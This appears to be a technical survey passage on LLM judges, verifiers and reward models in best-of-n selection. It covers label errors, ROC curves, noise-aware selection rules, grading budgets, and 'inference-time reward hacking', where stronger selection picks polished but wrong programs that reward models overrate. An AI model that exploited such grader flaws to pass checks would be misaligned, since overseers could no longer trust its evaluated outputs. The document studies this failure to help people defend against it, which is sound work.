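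Picariello and colleagues' knockout tournament assumes that language models compare two candidates more reliably than they score one or rank many. They cite earlier findings for this and say that they did not test it themselves. Their tournament needs fewer comparisons than judging every pair, since reducing four candidates to two takes only two comparisons. However, a single wrong comparison can eliminate the best candidate.

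### What the reference labels measure

Landesberg says the labels in his main test are scores that came with the data, but he does not say who or what assigned them. The data closely match those in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which also took its prompts from Chatbot Arena and its answers from the same five sources. In that paper, GPT-5 supplied the labels and a much cheaper model, GPT-4.1-nano, was the judge.

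If Landesberg reused those labels, the 21% measures agreement with GPT-5 and does not directly measure human preferences. It would also be surprising for GPT-5, which he names as the main judge, to agree so poorly with its own earlier scores, since it recovered 79.8% in his 40-prompt test. The main judge's scores may have come from GPT-4.1-nano. In another of his tests, with GPT-5.2 as the reference, GPT-4.1-nano had an overall correlation of 0.49 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.29, close to the main results. The paper leaves unclear which model the 21% describes, but the decomposition is valid for any judge and any labels.

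The labels also contain errors. Landesberg and Narayan's labels came from GPT-5, which scored each answer once, with randomness in its output. Random label errors make the highest label overstate the quality of the best answer, just as a judge's errors make its winning score too high. This makes the possible gain look larger than it is and recovery look smaller. If the judge's errors are independent of the label errors, the judge's recovery in true quality is at least as high as the measured figure.

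### Answers with a known fault

Researchers can test a judge without quality labels by planting an error in a good answer. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) does this for research agents, AI systems that search for sources and write long reports. A language model inserts one specific error into a copy of an agent's reasoning, its use of tools or its final report, and leaves the rest unchanged. Two annotators checked that the copy contained the error and the original did not. The judge scores each version separately and succeeds if the original gets the higher score.

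Of the 14 judges, the best succeeded on 45.7% of reasoning errors, 54.5% of tool-use errors and 47.5% of report errors. These rates are low partly because giving both answers the same score counts as a failure. Qwen3-32B succeeded on none of the 140 reasoning pairs, presumably because it scored the original and the copy equally in most of them. In best-of-2 selection, choosing at random between tied answers would pick the original half the time, so users would receive it more often than the published rates suggest.

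*Time to REFLECT* also defines a best-of-n task, in which the judge must find the original among several copies with different faults. For a judge that scores each version separately, this task is at least as hard as the hardest pair in the set, because the original has to outscore every copy. Suppose the judge scores the original above each of three faulty copies 80% of the time. It then picks the original 80% of the time if its failures always coincide, but only 40% of the time if they never do. Accuracy on pairs can therefore overstate how well the same judge selects from a larger set.

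### Missing candidates and wrong choices

A good test also distinguishes cases where the judge passed over a correct candidate from cases where there was none. The final check used by Picariello and colleagues, which can reject every candidate and start a new round, does not do this reliably.

The check covers only the tournament's two finalists. If the tournament eliminated the only correct candidate, the best the check can do is reject both. The system then responds as if the generator had failed, even though the judge made the error.

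Picariello and colleagues varied the number of candidates per round (1, 2 or 4) and the number of extra rounds allowed (0, 4 or 10). With their larger model, once either number was high, raising the other made little difference. Extra candidates and extra rounds both give the generator more chances to produce a correct answer and the judge more decisions to make. A developer therefore cannot tell from final accuracy alone whether the generator failed less often to produce a correct answer or the judge passed over correct answers less often. To separate the two, the developer can record whether each pool contained a correct answer and compare the share that did with final accuracy.

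*Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) separates generation from selection by varying the verifier. The first verifier accepts every program, the next three are artificial and reject about 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs, and the last is a full set of tests.

### Graders that say right or wrong

For a grader that only accepts or rejects, three numbers determine how trustworthy an accepted answer is. Suppose that a share p of the generator's answers to a prompt is correct, and that the grader accepts correct answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate f. Then a share pa of all answers is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. An accepted answer is correct with probability

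pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

Suppose half the answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the incorrect ones. Then 75% of the accepted answers are correct. If the judge instead accepts 60% of the incorrect answers, that share falls to 60%. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the acceptance rate for correct answers divided by the rate for incorrect ones, which is 3 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

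Reducing f usually helps more than raising a. If the grader accepted every correct answer but f stayed at 0.3, the 75% would rise only to 77%, whereas halving f to 0.15 would raise it to 86%. The generator may produce another correct answer after the grader rejects one, but a wrong answer that the grader accepts may reach the user.

In best-of-n selection, all accepted answers tie, so the procedure picks one of them at random. If the grader rejects every candidate, the procedure picks at random from all of them. For p = 0.5 and a = 0.9, the results are:

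| n | Coverage | Accuracy with f = 0.3 | Accuracy with f = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 65.0% | 57.5% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 73.4% | 59.8% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% |

Accuracy stops rising once the grader is almost certain to accept at least one candidate. After that, more candidates add correct and wrong answers to the accepted group in the same proportion. Stroebl et al. (2024) analysed this limit and, according to *VerifiAgent* (2025), showed that resampling with imperfect verifiers brings diminishing returns, especially when most of the errors are false positives (wrong answers the verifier accepts). *T1* (2025) proves that, for a generator that is right half the time and a grader that is better than chance, rejecting more wrong answers raises accuracy at every n from 2 upwards. A model that grades its own answers may accept more wrong ones, because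 it may miss the kinds of mistake it makes.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and combining results across prompts can mislead, just as overall correlation does. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with p = 0.9, and half are hard, with p = 0.1, while a = 0.9 and f = 0.3 for both. If the developer grades one answer per prompt, 75% of all accepted answers are correct, but most of them come from easy prompts. With many candidates per prompt, every prompt gets an accepted answer, which is correct 96% of the time on easy prompts and 25% on hard ones, for an average of 61%.

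### The grader's error curve

Most verifiers output a score, and the developer chooses the cutoff for acceptance. Raising the cutoff lowers both a and f. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a against f for every possible cutoff. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that, for a given prompt, p and this curve fully determine the accuracy of best-of-n.

They prove the same for *rejection sampling*, which draws answers one at a time and returns the first whose score reaches the cutoff. Its accuracy is the probability in the formula above, and it needs 1 / (pa + (1 − p)f) draws on average. With p = 0.5, a = 0.9 and f = 0.3, it reaches 75% accuracy with an average of 1.67 draws, while best-of-2 reaches 65%. Under weak assumptions, rejection sampling is more accurate than best-of-n for the same average number of draws, because it stops as soon as it finds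 an acceptable answer and saves the remaining draws for other prompts. However, the developer controls the number of draws only indirectly, through the cutoff, and cannot easily run them in parallel.

As the number of draws grows, both methods approach the same accuracy. Only the highest scores matter then, so the limit depends on the ratio a/f at the strictest cutoffs, which is the slope of the ROC curve at the origin. If the slope is k, the limit is kp / (kp + 1 − p). If some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 100%.

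The gain from the first few extra draws depends on the other end of the curve, where the cutoff is low and the grader rejects only the worst answers. A grader can be good at one end and poor at the other. For example, two graders might score answers from a generator with p = 0.5. Grader A recognises half of the wrong answers but cannot tell the other half from correct ones. Grader B gives a top score to 10% of the correct answers and to no wrong ones, and cannot tell the remaining answers apart.

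| n | Accuracy with grader A | Accuracy with grader B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| 4 | 66.4% | 57.1% |
| 16 | 66.7% | 76.8% |
| 64 | 66.7% | 98.0% |

A developer who tested both with four candidates would choose A, and with 64 candidates would get far worse answers as a result.

Dorner and colleagues prove that tests with few draws generally cannot rule out such a mistake. Even if a developer knows the exact accuracy of rejection sampling up to some budget, the same results could come from a grader with which accuracy would approach 100% with more draws, or from one with which it would approach 0%. If the ROC curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases as f grows, accuracy cannot fall with more draws, but it could still stay at its current level or rise to 100%. They prove a similar result for best-of-n.

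Their experiments with Qwen and Llama models show the same behaviour. On one school mathematics question, different verifiers gave similar accuracy with few candidates, but their accuracy diverged as the number of candidates grew. A developer who plans to use 64 candidates therefore needs to test the grader with 64 or measure how often the highest-scoring answers are wrong.

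## When some candidates are graded less reliably than others

The normal model assumes the grader's errors have the same spread for every candidate. If they don't, the highest-scoring candidate can be the wrong choice even though every score is right on average. Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution, so m = 0 and t = 1. One candidate scores 2 with an error standard deviation of 0.5, and another scores 3 with an error standard deviation of 2.

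Let σᵢ be the noise level of candidate i, meaning the standard deviation of its grading error. Shrinkage works as before, but each candidate now has its own factor. A candidate with score x has an expected quality of

m + (x − m) t² / (t² + σᵢ²)

This gives 2 / 1.25 = 1.6 for the first candidate and 3 / 5 = 0.6 for the second. The second candidate would need a score above 8 to be the better choice.

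Noise levels can differ among answers to the same prompt. For example, a short calculation may be easier to check than a long argument, or a developer may have graded some candidates five times and others once. This section assumes that the noise level doesn't depend on an answer's true quality.

### Choosing by expected quality

*Posterior-mean selection* returns the candidate with the highest posterior mean, which is its expected quality given its score and noise level. No other rule using the same information does better on average, because the expected quality of any rule's choice is the posterior mean of the candidate it returns.

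When two candidates are graded with noise levels of 0.5 and 2, the highest-score rule returns a candidate that is on average 0.32 above the mean, and posterior-mean selection returns one that is 0.40 above. A perfect grader would achieve 0.56, so switching to posterior-mean selection raises the share of that gain recovered from 57% to 71%.

Shrinkage can also favour the candidate with the less reliable score. If the two candidates score −1 and −3, their expected qualities are −0.8 and −0.6. The less reliably graded candidate is the better choice despite its lower score, because most of that score is probably error.

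If all errors are normal and equally large, posterior-mean selection and the highest-score rule agree. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) shows with an example that equal size alone is not enough. Suppose quality is either −1 or +1 and the error is either −10 or +10. A candidate that scores 9 then has a quality of −1, which is worse than the +1 of a candidate that scores −9.

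### The hidden-reward problem

Posterior-mean selection requires knowing how quality varies, which developers often don't. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues study how well a selector can do without this knowledge. Their selector chooses among n boxes (the candidates), each with a hidden reward of zero or more (the candidate's true quality). The rewards are independent draws from one distribution, which the selector doesn't know. For each box i, the selector sees an estimate (the score), equal to the reward plus a normal error with mean zero, and knows the noise level σᵢ. The selector picks one box and receives its reward.

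A selector can be compared with two benchmarks. The *optimal policy* uses the known reward distribution to compute each candidate's posterior mean reward, then picks the candidate with the highest. The *prophet* sees the actual rewards and always picks the largest, so the prophet's expected reward is the expected maximum of n draws. A selector's average selection loss is the prophet's expected reward minus the selector's own.

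A few candidates with very noisy scores can make the highest-score rule barely better than picking at random. Suppose the grader scores 12 of 16 candidates without error and the other four with enormous errors. One of those four wins 15 times in 16, whenever at least one of their errors is positive, and its expected quality is only average. With normal quality and t = 1, the highest-score rule gets only 0.10 above the average. Ignoring the four noisy candidates would give 1.63, close to the prophet's 1.77.

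Azizzadenesheli and colleagues prove a general version of this for any reward distribution and any n of at least 46. They make about 6 ln n boxes very noisy and leave the others exact. The proof has four steps.

1. They choose a value B so high that even the largest of the n rewards almost never exceeds it, and give the noisy boxes a noise level of 6B√(ln n).
2. With probability at least 1 − 1/n³, at least one noisy box has an error above B. Its estimate then almost always exceeds every exact box's, so the highest-score rule picks a noisy box.
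3. The estimate of a noisy box carries little information about its reward. Given that estimate, the expected reward is at most twice the average reward, except in rare cases. Those cases add at most twice the average again, so the highest-score rule gets at most four times the average reward.
4. The best exact box is worth at least half of the prophet's expected reward, because at least half of the boxes are exact. The optimal policy does at least as well.

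Picking the candidate with the highest score can do far worse than picking the best of the candidates that are graded exactly. Suppose there are 1,000 boxes, and each has a 1/1,000 chance of containing a reward of 1,000 and is otherwise empty, so the average reward is 1. About 41 boxes have noisy scores, with a noise level almost 16 times the largest possible reward, and the rest are scored exactly. Picking the highest score yields at most 4 on average, while picking the best exactly scored box yields about 617.

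The bound is less useful for answers graded on an ordinary scale. If answers average 6 out of 10, four times the average is 24, which is above the maximum score. The theorem is informative only when the best reward is many times the average, but the 16-candidate example shows that the same mechanism harms selection even without such extreme rewards.

### Subtracting a penalty for noise

A simple remedy is to subtract a multiple of each candidate's noise level from its score and pick the candidate with the highest result, xᵢ − cσᵢ. *Comparing predicted prices in auctions for online advertising* (Bax, Kuratti and colleagues, 2011) proposed this for websites that show the ad with the highest estimated revenue. Some advertisers pay only if a user clicks or buys, so the website has to estimate how often that happens. After 10,000 displays, the estimate of a 1% click rate is off by about 8% on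 average, and the estimate of a 0.1% purchase rate by about 25%. Overestimates therefore make pay-per-purchase ads win too often.

Bax and colleagues prove that a small enough penalty always beats no penalty if there are at least three candidates with unequal noise levels. A tiny penalty changes the choice only when two candidates nearly tie for the top score. In their example, each candidate is worth 7 or 10, and the noise levels are 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the exact candidate nearly ties with a noisy one of different value. They tie near the exact candidate's value, and the noisy candidate's score is off by about 3 points whether that value is 7 or 10. The third candidate is more likely to score below 10 than below 7, so a near-tie for first place is more likely at 10, when the exact candidate is the better of the two.

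In the earlier example, which has only two candidates, with noise levels of 0.5 and 2, any penalty lowers the expected quality of the choice, while posterior-mean selection raises it. The penalty is the same for high and low scores, but the right correction lowers scores above the mean, raises scores below it, and grows with distance from the mean.

A penalty can also fail with many candidates. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues construct a case with one exact box, a small group of slightly noisy boxes and a very large group of very noisy ones. If c is below √(ln n / 2), some very noisy box has an error large enough to overcome its penalty and win. If c is higher, the penalty pushes the slightly noisy boxes below the exact one, so the selector picks the exact box, whose expected value is only the average because it is a single draw. Either way, the selector misses the slightly noisy group, where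 the best box is worth a constant share of the prophet's reward. Choosing c after seeing the scores doesn't help, because with high probability every value of c fails on the same scores.

This result covers every reward distribution with a monotone hazard rate, which roughly means that its upper tail is no heavier than an exponential distribution's. But the proof requires n to be at least e⁶⁰⁶, a number with 264 digits. The proof shows that penalties have no general guarantee, but not that they fail with 16 or 64 candidates.

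### A rule that needs only the order of the noise levels

The obvious solution is to discard the very noisy boxes, but how much noise is too much depends on the unknown reward distribution. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues get around this with a random cutoff:

1. Draw a number α between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
2. Keep the share α of the boxes with the lowest noise levels.
3. Among those, pick the one with the highest score.

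Suppose a share u of the boxes is reliable, meaning that each has a noise level of at most M / (5√(2 ln n)), where M is the expected maximum of u·n rewards. For n = 100, this limit is about a fifteenth of M. For any reward distribution and any n of at least 4, the rule's expected reward is then at least u²/20 of the prophet's.

The proof first shows that, with probability at least one half, no error in the reliable group exceeds M/5. In that case, if α is at most u, the rule keeps only reliable boxes. The best of them is worth at least (α/u)M on average, and the errors reduce the reward by at most 2M/5. Averaging the difference over α from 0 to u, and counting larger values of α as zero, gives uM/10. Halving this to allow for the cases with larger errors gives uM/20. Since M is at least u times the prophet's reward, the rule earns at least u²/20 of that reward on average.

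The guarantee is weak for small n. Picking a box at random earns at least 1/n of the prophet's reward, so the theorem guarantees more than a random pick only if n exceeds 20/u². If half the boxes are reliable, n must exceed 80. For rewards with a monotone hazard rate, a variant that keeps the n^α least noisy boxes needs only nᵘ reliable ones, but it guarantees only u²/576 of the prophet's reward.

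If too few boxes are reliable, even the optimal policy can fall far short of the prophet. In the conference version of their paper, Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2026) conclude that their rule is optimal against the prophet, up to constants.

In practice the rule does better than its guarantee suggests. For the example with 12 exact and four extremely noisy candidates, the results are:

| Rule | Selected, above average | Recovery |
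|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.10 | 6% |
| Penalty with c = 1 | 0.82 | 46% |
| Random cutoff, then highest score | 0.96 | 55% |
| Penalty with c = 2 | 1.49 | 84% |
| Highest score among the 12 exact candidates | 1.63 | 92% |

The random cutoff loses quality mainly because it often discards exact candidates too. A penalty with c = 2 does better here, despite having no guarantee. A developer with labelled answers from earlier prompts can test several cutoffs and penalties, so doesn't need to pick one at random.

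### Worst-case regret

In *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations*, Mahdian, Mao and Wang (2022) make no assumption about how quality varies. An adversary chooses the true qualities, and the selector knows only the scores and the distribution of each candidate's error, which need not be normal. They judge a rule by its *regret*, its average selection loss for the worst possible set of qualities.

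The highest-score rule can be arbitrarily worse than the best rule here, even with two candidates and errors that average zero. Suppose one candidate has a known quality of 0. The other's error is −1 nine times in ten and otherwise a positive number between 1 and 2,981, usually near the low end. If its true quality is just below 1, its score is negative 90% of the time, and the highest-score rule then selects the worse candidate. The regret is about 0.9, the worst case for this rule. Adding 0.8 to the second candidate's score before comparing reduces the worst-case regret to 0.18.

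Mahdian and colleagues prove that a correction of this kind works for any number of candidates. Each candidate gets an offset that depends only on its own error distribution, and the regret is at most 57,000 times the lowest that any rule can achieve. If the errors are symmetric, all the offsets are zero, so picking the highest score has the same guarantee, however much the noise levels differ.

This is compatible with the hidden-reward results, even though normal errors are symmetric, because the two problems make different assumptions about how good the candidates can be. Suppose one candidate has a noise level of 100. An adversary can make it 100 points better than all the others, so ignoring it could lose as much quality as trusting it, and no rule can keep the regret small. If all qualities instead come from one distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a candidate that much better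 is practically impossible, and ignoring the noisy one loses little. The hidden-reward problem is closer to standard best-of-n selection, where one generator writes every candidate.

### Which candidates to grade again

So far the noise levels have been fixed. If the grader can score a candidate k times with independent errors, averaging the scores reduces the noise level from σᵢ to σᵢ/√k. Averaging does not reduce an error that repeats in every grading. The question is how to divide a limited number of gradings among the candidates.

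Choosing the best candidate when some are graded less reliably than others is a problem in *ranking and selection*, a branch of statistics that researchers also apply to computer simulation. The review *Simulation optimization* (2017) describes two versions of the problem. The first is to identify the best option with a given probability in as few simulation runs as possible. The second, called optimal computing budget allocation, is to make the best choice possible within a fixed budget.

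We can separate a candidate from the leader only when the error in its average score is small compared with the gap between their true qualities. The number of gradings it needs therefore increases with the variance of its scores, σᵢ², and decreases with the square of the gap. *Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy* (Ma, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives this ratio, σᵢ² / gapᵢ², as the basic measure of how many gradings a candidate needs, ignoring constants and logarithms. The leader's gap is its distance from the runner-up.

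The next table shows three ways to divide 55 gradings among four candidates. The last row gives the approximate chance of a wrong choice if grading errors are normally distributed and the highest average score wins.

| Candidate | True quality | Noise level | σ² / gap² | Equal | By σ² | By σ² / gap² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 1.00 | 14 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 4.00 | 14 | 22 | 40 |
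| 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.44 | 14 | 22 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.06 | 13 | 5 | 1 |
| Wrong choice | | | | 4.7% | 4.5% | 1.5% |

The grades for candidates 2 and 3 are equally noisy, but candidate 2 gets ten times as many gradings because it is a close contender. The ratio gives a good but not optimal division, since moving seven gradings from candidate 2 to candidate 1 would lower the chance of a wrong choice to about 1.1%.

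*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) divides gradings by variance alone, which suits its goal of making every score in a dataset accurate. Its method minimises the largest error in any answer's average score. When the variances are known, each answer gets a number of gradings proportional to σᵢ². In best-of-n selection, however, this rule wastes 22 gradings on candidate 3, which has little chance of being the best.

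A developer doesn't know the gaps in advance, since knowing them would mean knowing the best candidate. Ma and colleagues describe a standard solution that works in rounds. The grader scores every remaining candidate enough times to reach a target accuracy, and the procedure drops those that are clearly behind the leader. It then tightens the target, for instance by halving the allowed error, and repeats with the candidates that are left.

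Grading until only one candidate remains isn't always worthwhile. Separating answers of quality 8.0 and 7.9 takes about 100 times as many gradings as separating answers of quality 8 and 7, but reduces selection loss by at most 0.1 points. Ma and colleagues also cover a version that stops once it has found a candidate within a chosen distance of the best.

Regrading some candidates more times than others brings back the problem from the start of this section. After the last division in the table, candidate 2's average score has a noise level of 0.32 and candidate 4's single score has a noise level of 1. The developer should therefore shrink the averages by different amounts before choosing.

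With several judges, price also matters. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) studies judges whose prices are known but whose variances are unknown and differ from answer to answer. If the variances were known and every judge were right on average, the best judge for an answer would be the one with the lowest price times variance. For example, a judge that costs 1 cent and has a standard deviation of 2 would beat one that costs 5 cents and has a standard deviation of 1, because 5 cents buys five gradings from the cheaper judge, and their average has a standard deviation of 0.89.

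### Unknown noise levels

A language-model judge usually returns a score without a noise level. Saha and colleagues estimate the noise by having the judge grade each answer a few times and measuring how much the scores vary. They then give each further grading to the answer with the highest ratio of variance to number of gradings so far, using a cautious upper estimate of the variance. In their experiments, this achieved the same worst-case accuracy with almost half as many gradings as the closest practical alternatives.

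This caution is needed because a few gradings give a poor estimate of variance. With five gradings and normal errors, the estimate has a standard deviation of 71% of the true variance. A judge that uses few distinct scores may also give an answer the same score all five times, which makes the estimated noise zero. A developer who relied on that estimate would not shrink the score at all and would never grade the answer again. Ma and colleagues warn of the same danger in their setting, where using an estimated variance directly in the procedure can make it stop too early and return the wrong candidate.

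Repeated grading also measures only how much the judge's scores vary around their average. Saha and colleagues assume that this average is the true quality. If it isn't, the measured noise is too low, and an answer that the judge consistently misgrades looks reliably graded.

A rough estimate of the noise level can be enough to choose well. In the opening example, the candidate with score 3 has a noise level of 2, but the developer picks the right candidate with any estimate above 0.94. If they estimate 0.5, the same as the other candidate's noise level, they calculate an expected quality of 2.4 for the candidate with score 3 and wrongly pick that candidate. If they know only which of the two scores is less reliable, they can't calculate expected qualities, but they can still use the random cutoff.

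## When adding candidates makes the choice worse

In the normal model, each extra candidate raises the expected quality of the selected answer, even if the grader is poor. With other kinds of grading error, quality can fall as n grows, and the selected answer can be worse than a random pick. Whether this happens depends on the quality of the answers with the very highest scores.

### Quality at the top of the ranking

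Let u be an answer's score quantile, meaning the share of the generator's possible answers to the prompt that score lower. An answer with u = 0.99 is at the bottom edge of the top 1%. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of the answers at that quantile, and V(n) the expected quality of the answer that best-of-n selects. If no two scores tie,

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

The derivation starts with a random answer's quantile, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A candidate at quantile u wins if the other n − 1 all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. Its expected contribution is therefore the integral of Q(u) uⁿ⁻¹, and all n candidates contribute equally. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, build their analysis on this identity and credit it to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025).

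The factor n uⁿ⁻¹ is the weight on each quantile u. Half of the weight lies above the 84th percentile for n = 4, above the 96th for n = 16 and above about the 99th for n = 64. A developer who uses 64 candidates therefore depends mostly on which answers the grader ranks in roughly the top 1%.

Suppose a grader ranks 99% of answers perfectly, with quality rising steadily from 0 to 9.9 as scores rise. But it gives the top 1% of scores to fluent nonsense with an average quality of 2.

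| n | Chance that the candidates include fluent nonsense | Quality of the selected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.92 |
| 4 | 4% | 7.69 |
| 11 | 10% | 8.33 |
| 16 | 15% | 8.23 |
| 64 | 47% | 6.07 |
| 256 | 92% | 2.60 |

Best-of-n selects the nonsense whenever it is among the candidates. Quality peaks at 11 candidates, and at 256 the user would do better picking an answer at random.

A second identity gives the value of one more candidate:

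V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u)

The new candidate changes the result only if it outscores the current leader, and the gain is then the difference in Q between their two quantiles. The factor uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that the leader is below u and the new candidate is above it. It is largest at u = n/(n + 1), which is the 80th percentile for n = 4 and the 98.5th for n = 64.

This factor is never negative, so V(n) can fall only if Q falls somewhere. Gui and colleagues also prove that V(n) has no more turning points than Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(n) does the same or moves in only one direction. In that case, a developer can stop once an extra candidate fails to help, because no later one will help either. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* lists four patterns as selection becomes stronger: quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall,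 fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

Tests with few candidates can miss a grading fault that affects only the very top answers. If two graders differ only in how they treat the top share δ of answers, their values of V(n) differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of quality. On a ten-point scale, a fault in the top 0.1% can change V(n) by at most 0.16 points with 16 candidates, but by up to 6.3 points with 1,000. A curve that rises up to some n therefore doesn't establish what happens at larger n. This agrees with what Dorner and colleagues proved for verifiers.

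### What an extreme score reveals

If quality has an upper limit and grading errors are independent of quality, a score far above that limit must contain a large error. The value of picking the highest score then depends on whether such a score still makes a good answer more likely than a bad one.

If right answers have quality 1 and wrong ones 0, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an answer with score x is right:

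odds = (odds before grading) × p(x − 1) / p(x)

Here p is the probability density of the errors. A right answer scores x when its error is x − 1, and a wrong one when its error is x. The table compares three error distributions, all with a scale parameter of 1, and assumes that half of the answers are right. The Laplace density falls by the same factor with each unit the error moves away from zero. Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom resembles the normal distribution near the centre but has much heavier tails.

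| Score | Chance of being right, normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

Suppose a grader gives an answer a score of 100, which requires an error of 99 if the answer is right and 100 if it is wrong. With normal errors, an error of 100 is so much rarer than one of 99 that the answer is almost certainly right. With Student's t errors, an error of 99 is only 4% more likely than one of 100, so we can infer that the grader made an enormous error, but almost nothing about whether the answer is right.

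Gui and colleagues give the general rule. Let λ be the rate at which ln p(x) falls far out in the upper tail. As n grows, the expected quality of the selected answer approaches

E[q exp(λq)] / E[exp(λq)]

where q is the quality of a random answer and E is the average. There are three cases.

- For normal errors, λ is infinite and the limit is the highest possible quality. Progress is slow, however. If answers are right or wrong, the remaining error rate shrinks more slowly than any power of n.
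- For Laplace errors with scale b, λ is 1/b and quality levels off between the average and the maximum. In the example, the plateau is at 73% accuracy.
- For heavier tails, λ is zero and the limit is the average quality, the same as for a random pick. If some number of candidates does better than random, quality must therefore peak and then fall.

In the Student's t example, accuracy rises from 50% with one candidate to about 73% with 11, then falls to 66% with 100, 58% with 1,000 and 54% with 10,000. Where the peak falls depends mainly on how heavy the tail is. Gui and colleagues calculate that the best n is 5 for 1 degree of freedom, 11 for 3, and 22 to 24 for 5. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changes the best n, although it lowers the accuracy at the peak.

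They also show that adding candidates is safe for every distribution of quality exactly when the error density is *log-concave*, meaning that ln p(x) never curves upwards. Normal and Laplace errors meet this condition. For any independent errors that don't, there is some mixture of right and wrong answers for which Q falls somewhere.

Even rare errors can break the condition. Suppose a grader's errors are normally distributed, except that one grading in 10,000 has a heavy-tailed error. As candidates are added, the most extreme scores come almost entirely from those rare gradings, and the quality of the selected candidate eventually returns to the average. Making the heavy-tailed errors rarer only delays this. At a rate of one in 10,000, they can lower accuracy by at most 1 percentage point with up to 100 candidates, so a test of that size would probably not detect them.

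### Errors that are larger for bad answers

So far, the grader's errors have not depended on the quality of the answer. If a grader scores good answers consistently but sometimes greatly overrates wrong ones, adding candidates can make selection less accurate than picking at random, even when all the errors are normally distributed.

Suppose half of the answers are right. Right answers get scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers get scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so the grader is accurate on average for both kinds.

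| n | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 4 | 58% |
| 16 | 40% |
| 64 | 16% |

A score of 4 is three standard deviations above the mean for right answers but only two above the mean for wrong ones. At that score, wrong answers outnumber right ones by about six to one, and the ratio grows without limit as scores rise. The best rule here would return the candidate whose score is closest to 4/3, where the share of right answers is highest.

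The correlation between score and correctness in this example is 0.30, the same as the within-prompt correlation in Landesberg's mathematics test. A correlation alone therefore cannot show whether a grader is safe to use with many candidates.

Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if errors are normal with a standard deviation that depends on quality, and one quality level has the largest standard deviation, the selected answer's expected quality approaches that level as n grows. This happens because the log probability density of an extreme score x contains the term −x²/2σ², where σ is the standard deviation at that quality. Apart from its effect on σ, an answer's quality affects only smaller terms, proportional to x, so at extreme scores a difference in noise outweighs any difference in quality.

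Noise causes this much harm only when it is largest for bad answers. If it is equally large for the best and worst answers, the squared terms cancel and the smaller terms favour the best answers. Gui and colleagues simulated such a case, with quality spread evenly around zero and noise proportional to quality's distance from zero, and found that adding candidates kept helping.

### Tests with simulated scores

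Gui and colleagues simulated 162 combinations of quality distribution, error type and correlation, with up to 512 candidates. In 54 of them, quality was spread evenly over a bounded range, as their theory assumes. In 24 of these 54, the chosen candidate's quality peaked and then fell as candidates were added. All 24 had errors from Student's t distributions with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom. Quality never clearly fell with normal or Laplace errors.

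With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at n = 512. The theory predicts that it would eventually fall too, but only far beyond the tested range. For practical purposes, such a grader behaves like one with normal errors.

When scores correlated more strongly with quality, the fall in quality began at a larger n and was smaller. For the heaviest tail tested, quality peaked at n = 12 with a correlation of 0.5 and at n = 32 with a correlation of 0.95. The loss after the peak shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality.

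Another 12 simulations used normally distributed errors whose size depended on answer quality. When errors were largest for good answers, the quality of the selected answer rose up to 512 candidates in all six cases. When errors were largest for bad answers, it peaked and then fell in four of six. The largest fall was 1.94 standard deviations, and the selected answers ended up worse than random ones. These simulations confirm the mathematics but cannot show which kinds of error real graders make.

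### Tests with reward models

Gui and colleagues used PPE, a public dataset with 32 answers per prompt from four language models. The answers cover mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming. Thirteen trained reward models scored them, which gives 65 combinations of task and reward model. For each combination, the researchers compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers to a prompt with that of all 32.

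The top four were worse than average in only six combinations, all of them in programming:

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 32, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 |

For four of the six, the selected program was worse on average than a random one at every n above 1. The losses for Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B could be due to chance, because the researchers ran many tests.

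The highest-scoring wrong programs tended to look polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, more likely to run without syntax errors, and more likely to come with documentation, but they contained fewer examples and built-in checks. These differences do not show which feature caused the reward models' high scores.

The failures also depended on the generator. The four programs Eurus-7B ranked highest were 13.0 points more accurate than average when Llama 3 8B had written them, but 12.7 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku had. A developer who replaces the generator therefore needs to retest the reward model. The generators in PPE date from 2024, so the low failure rate may not hold for current ones.

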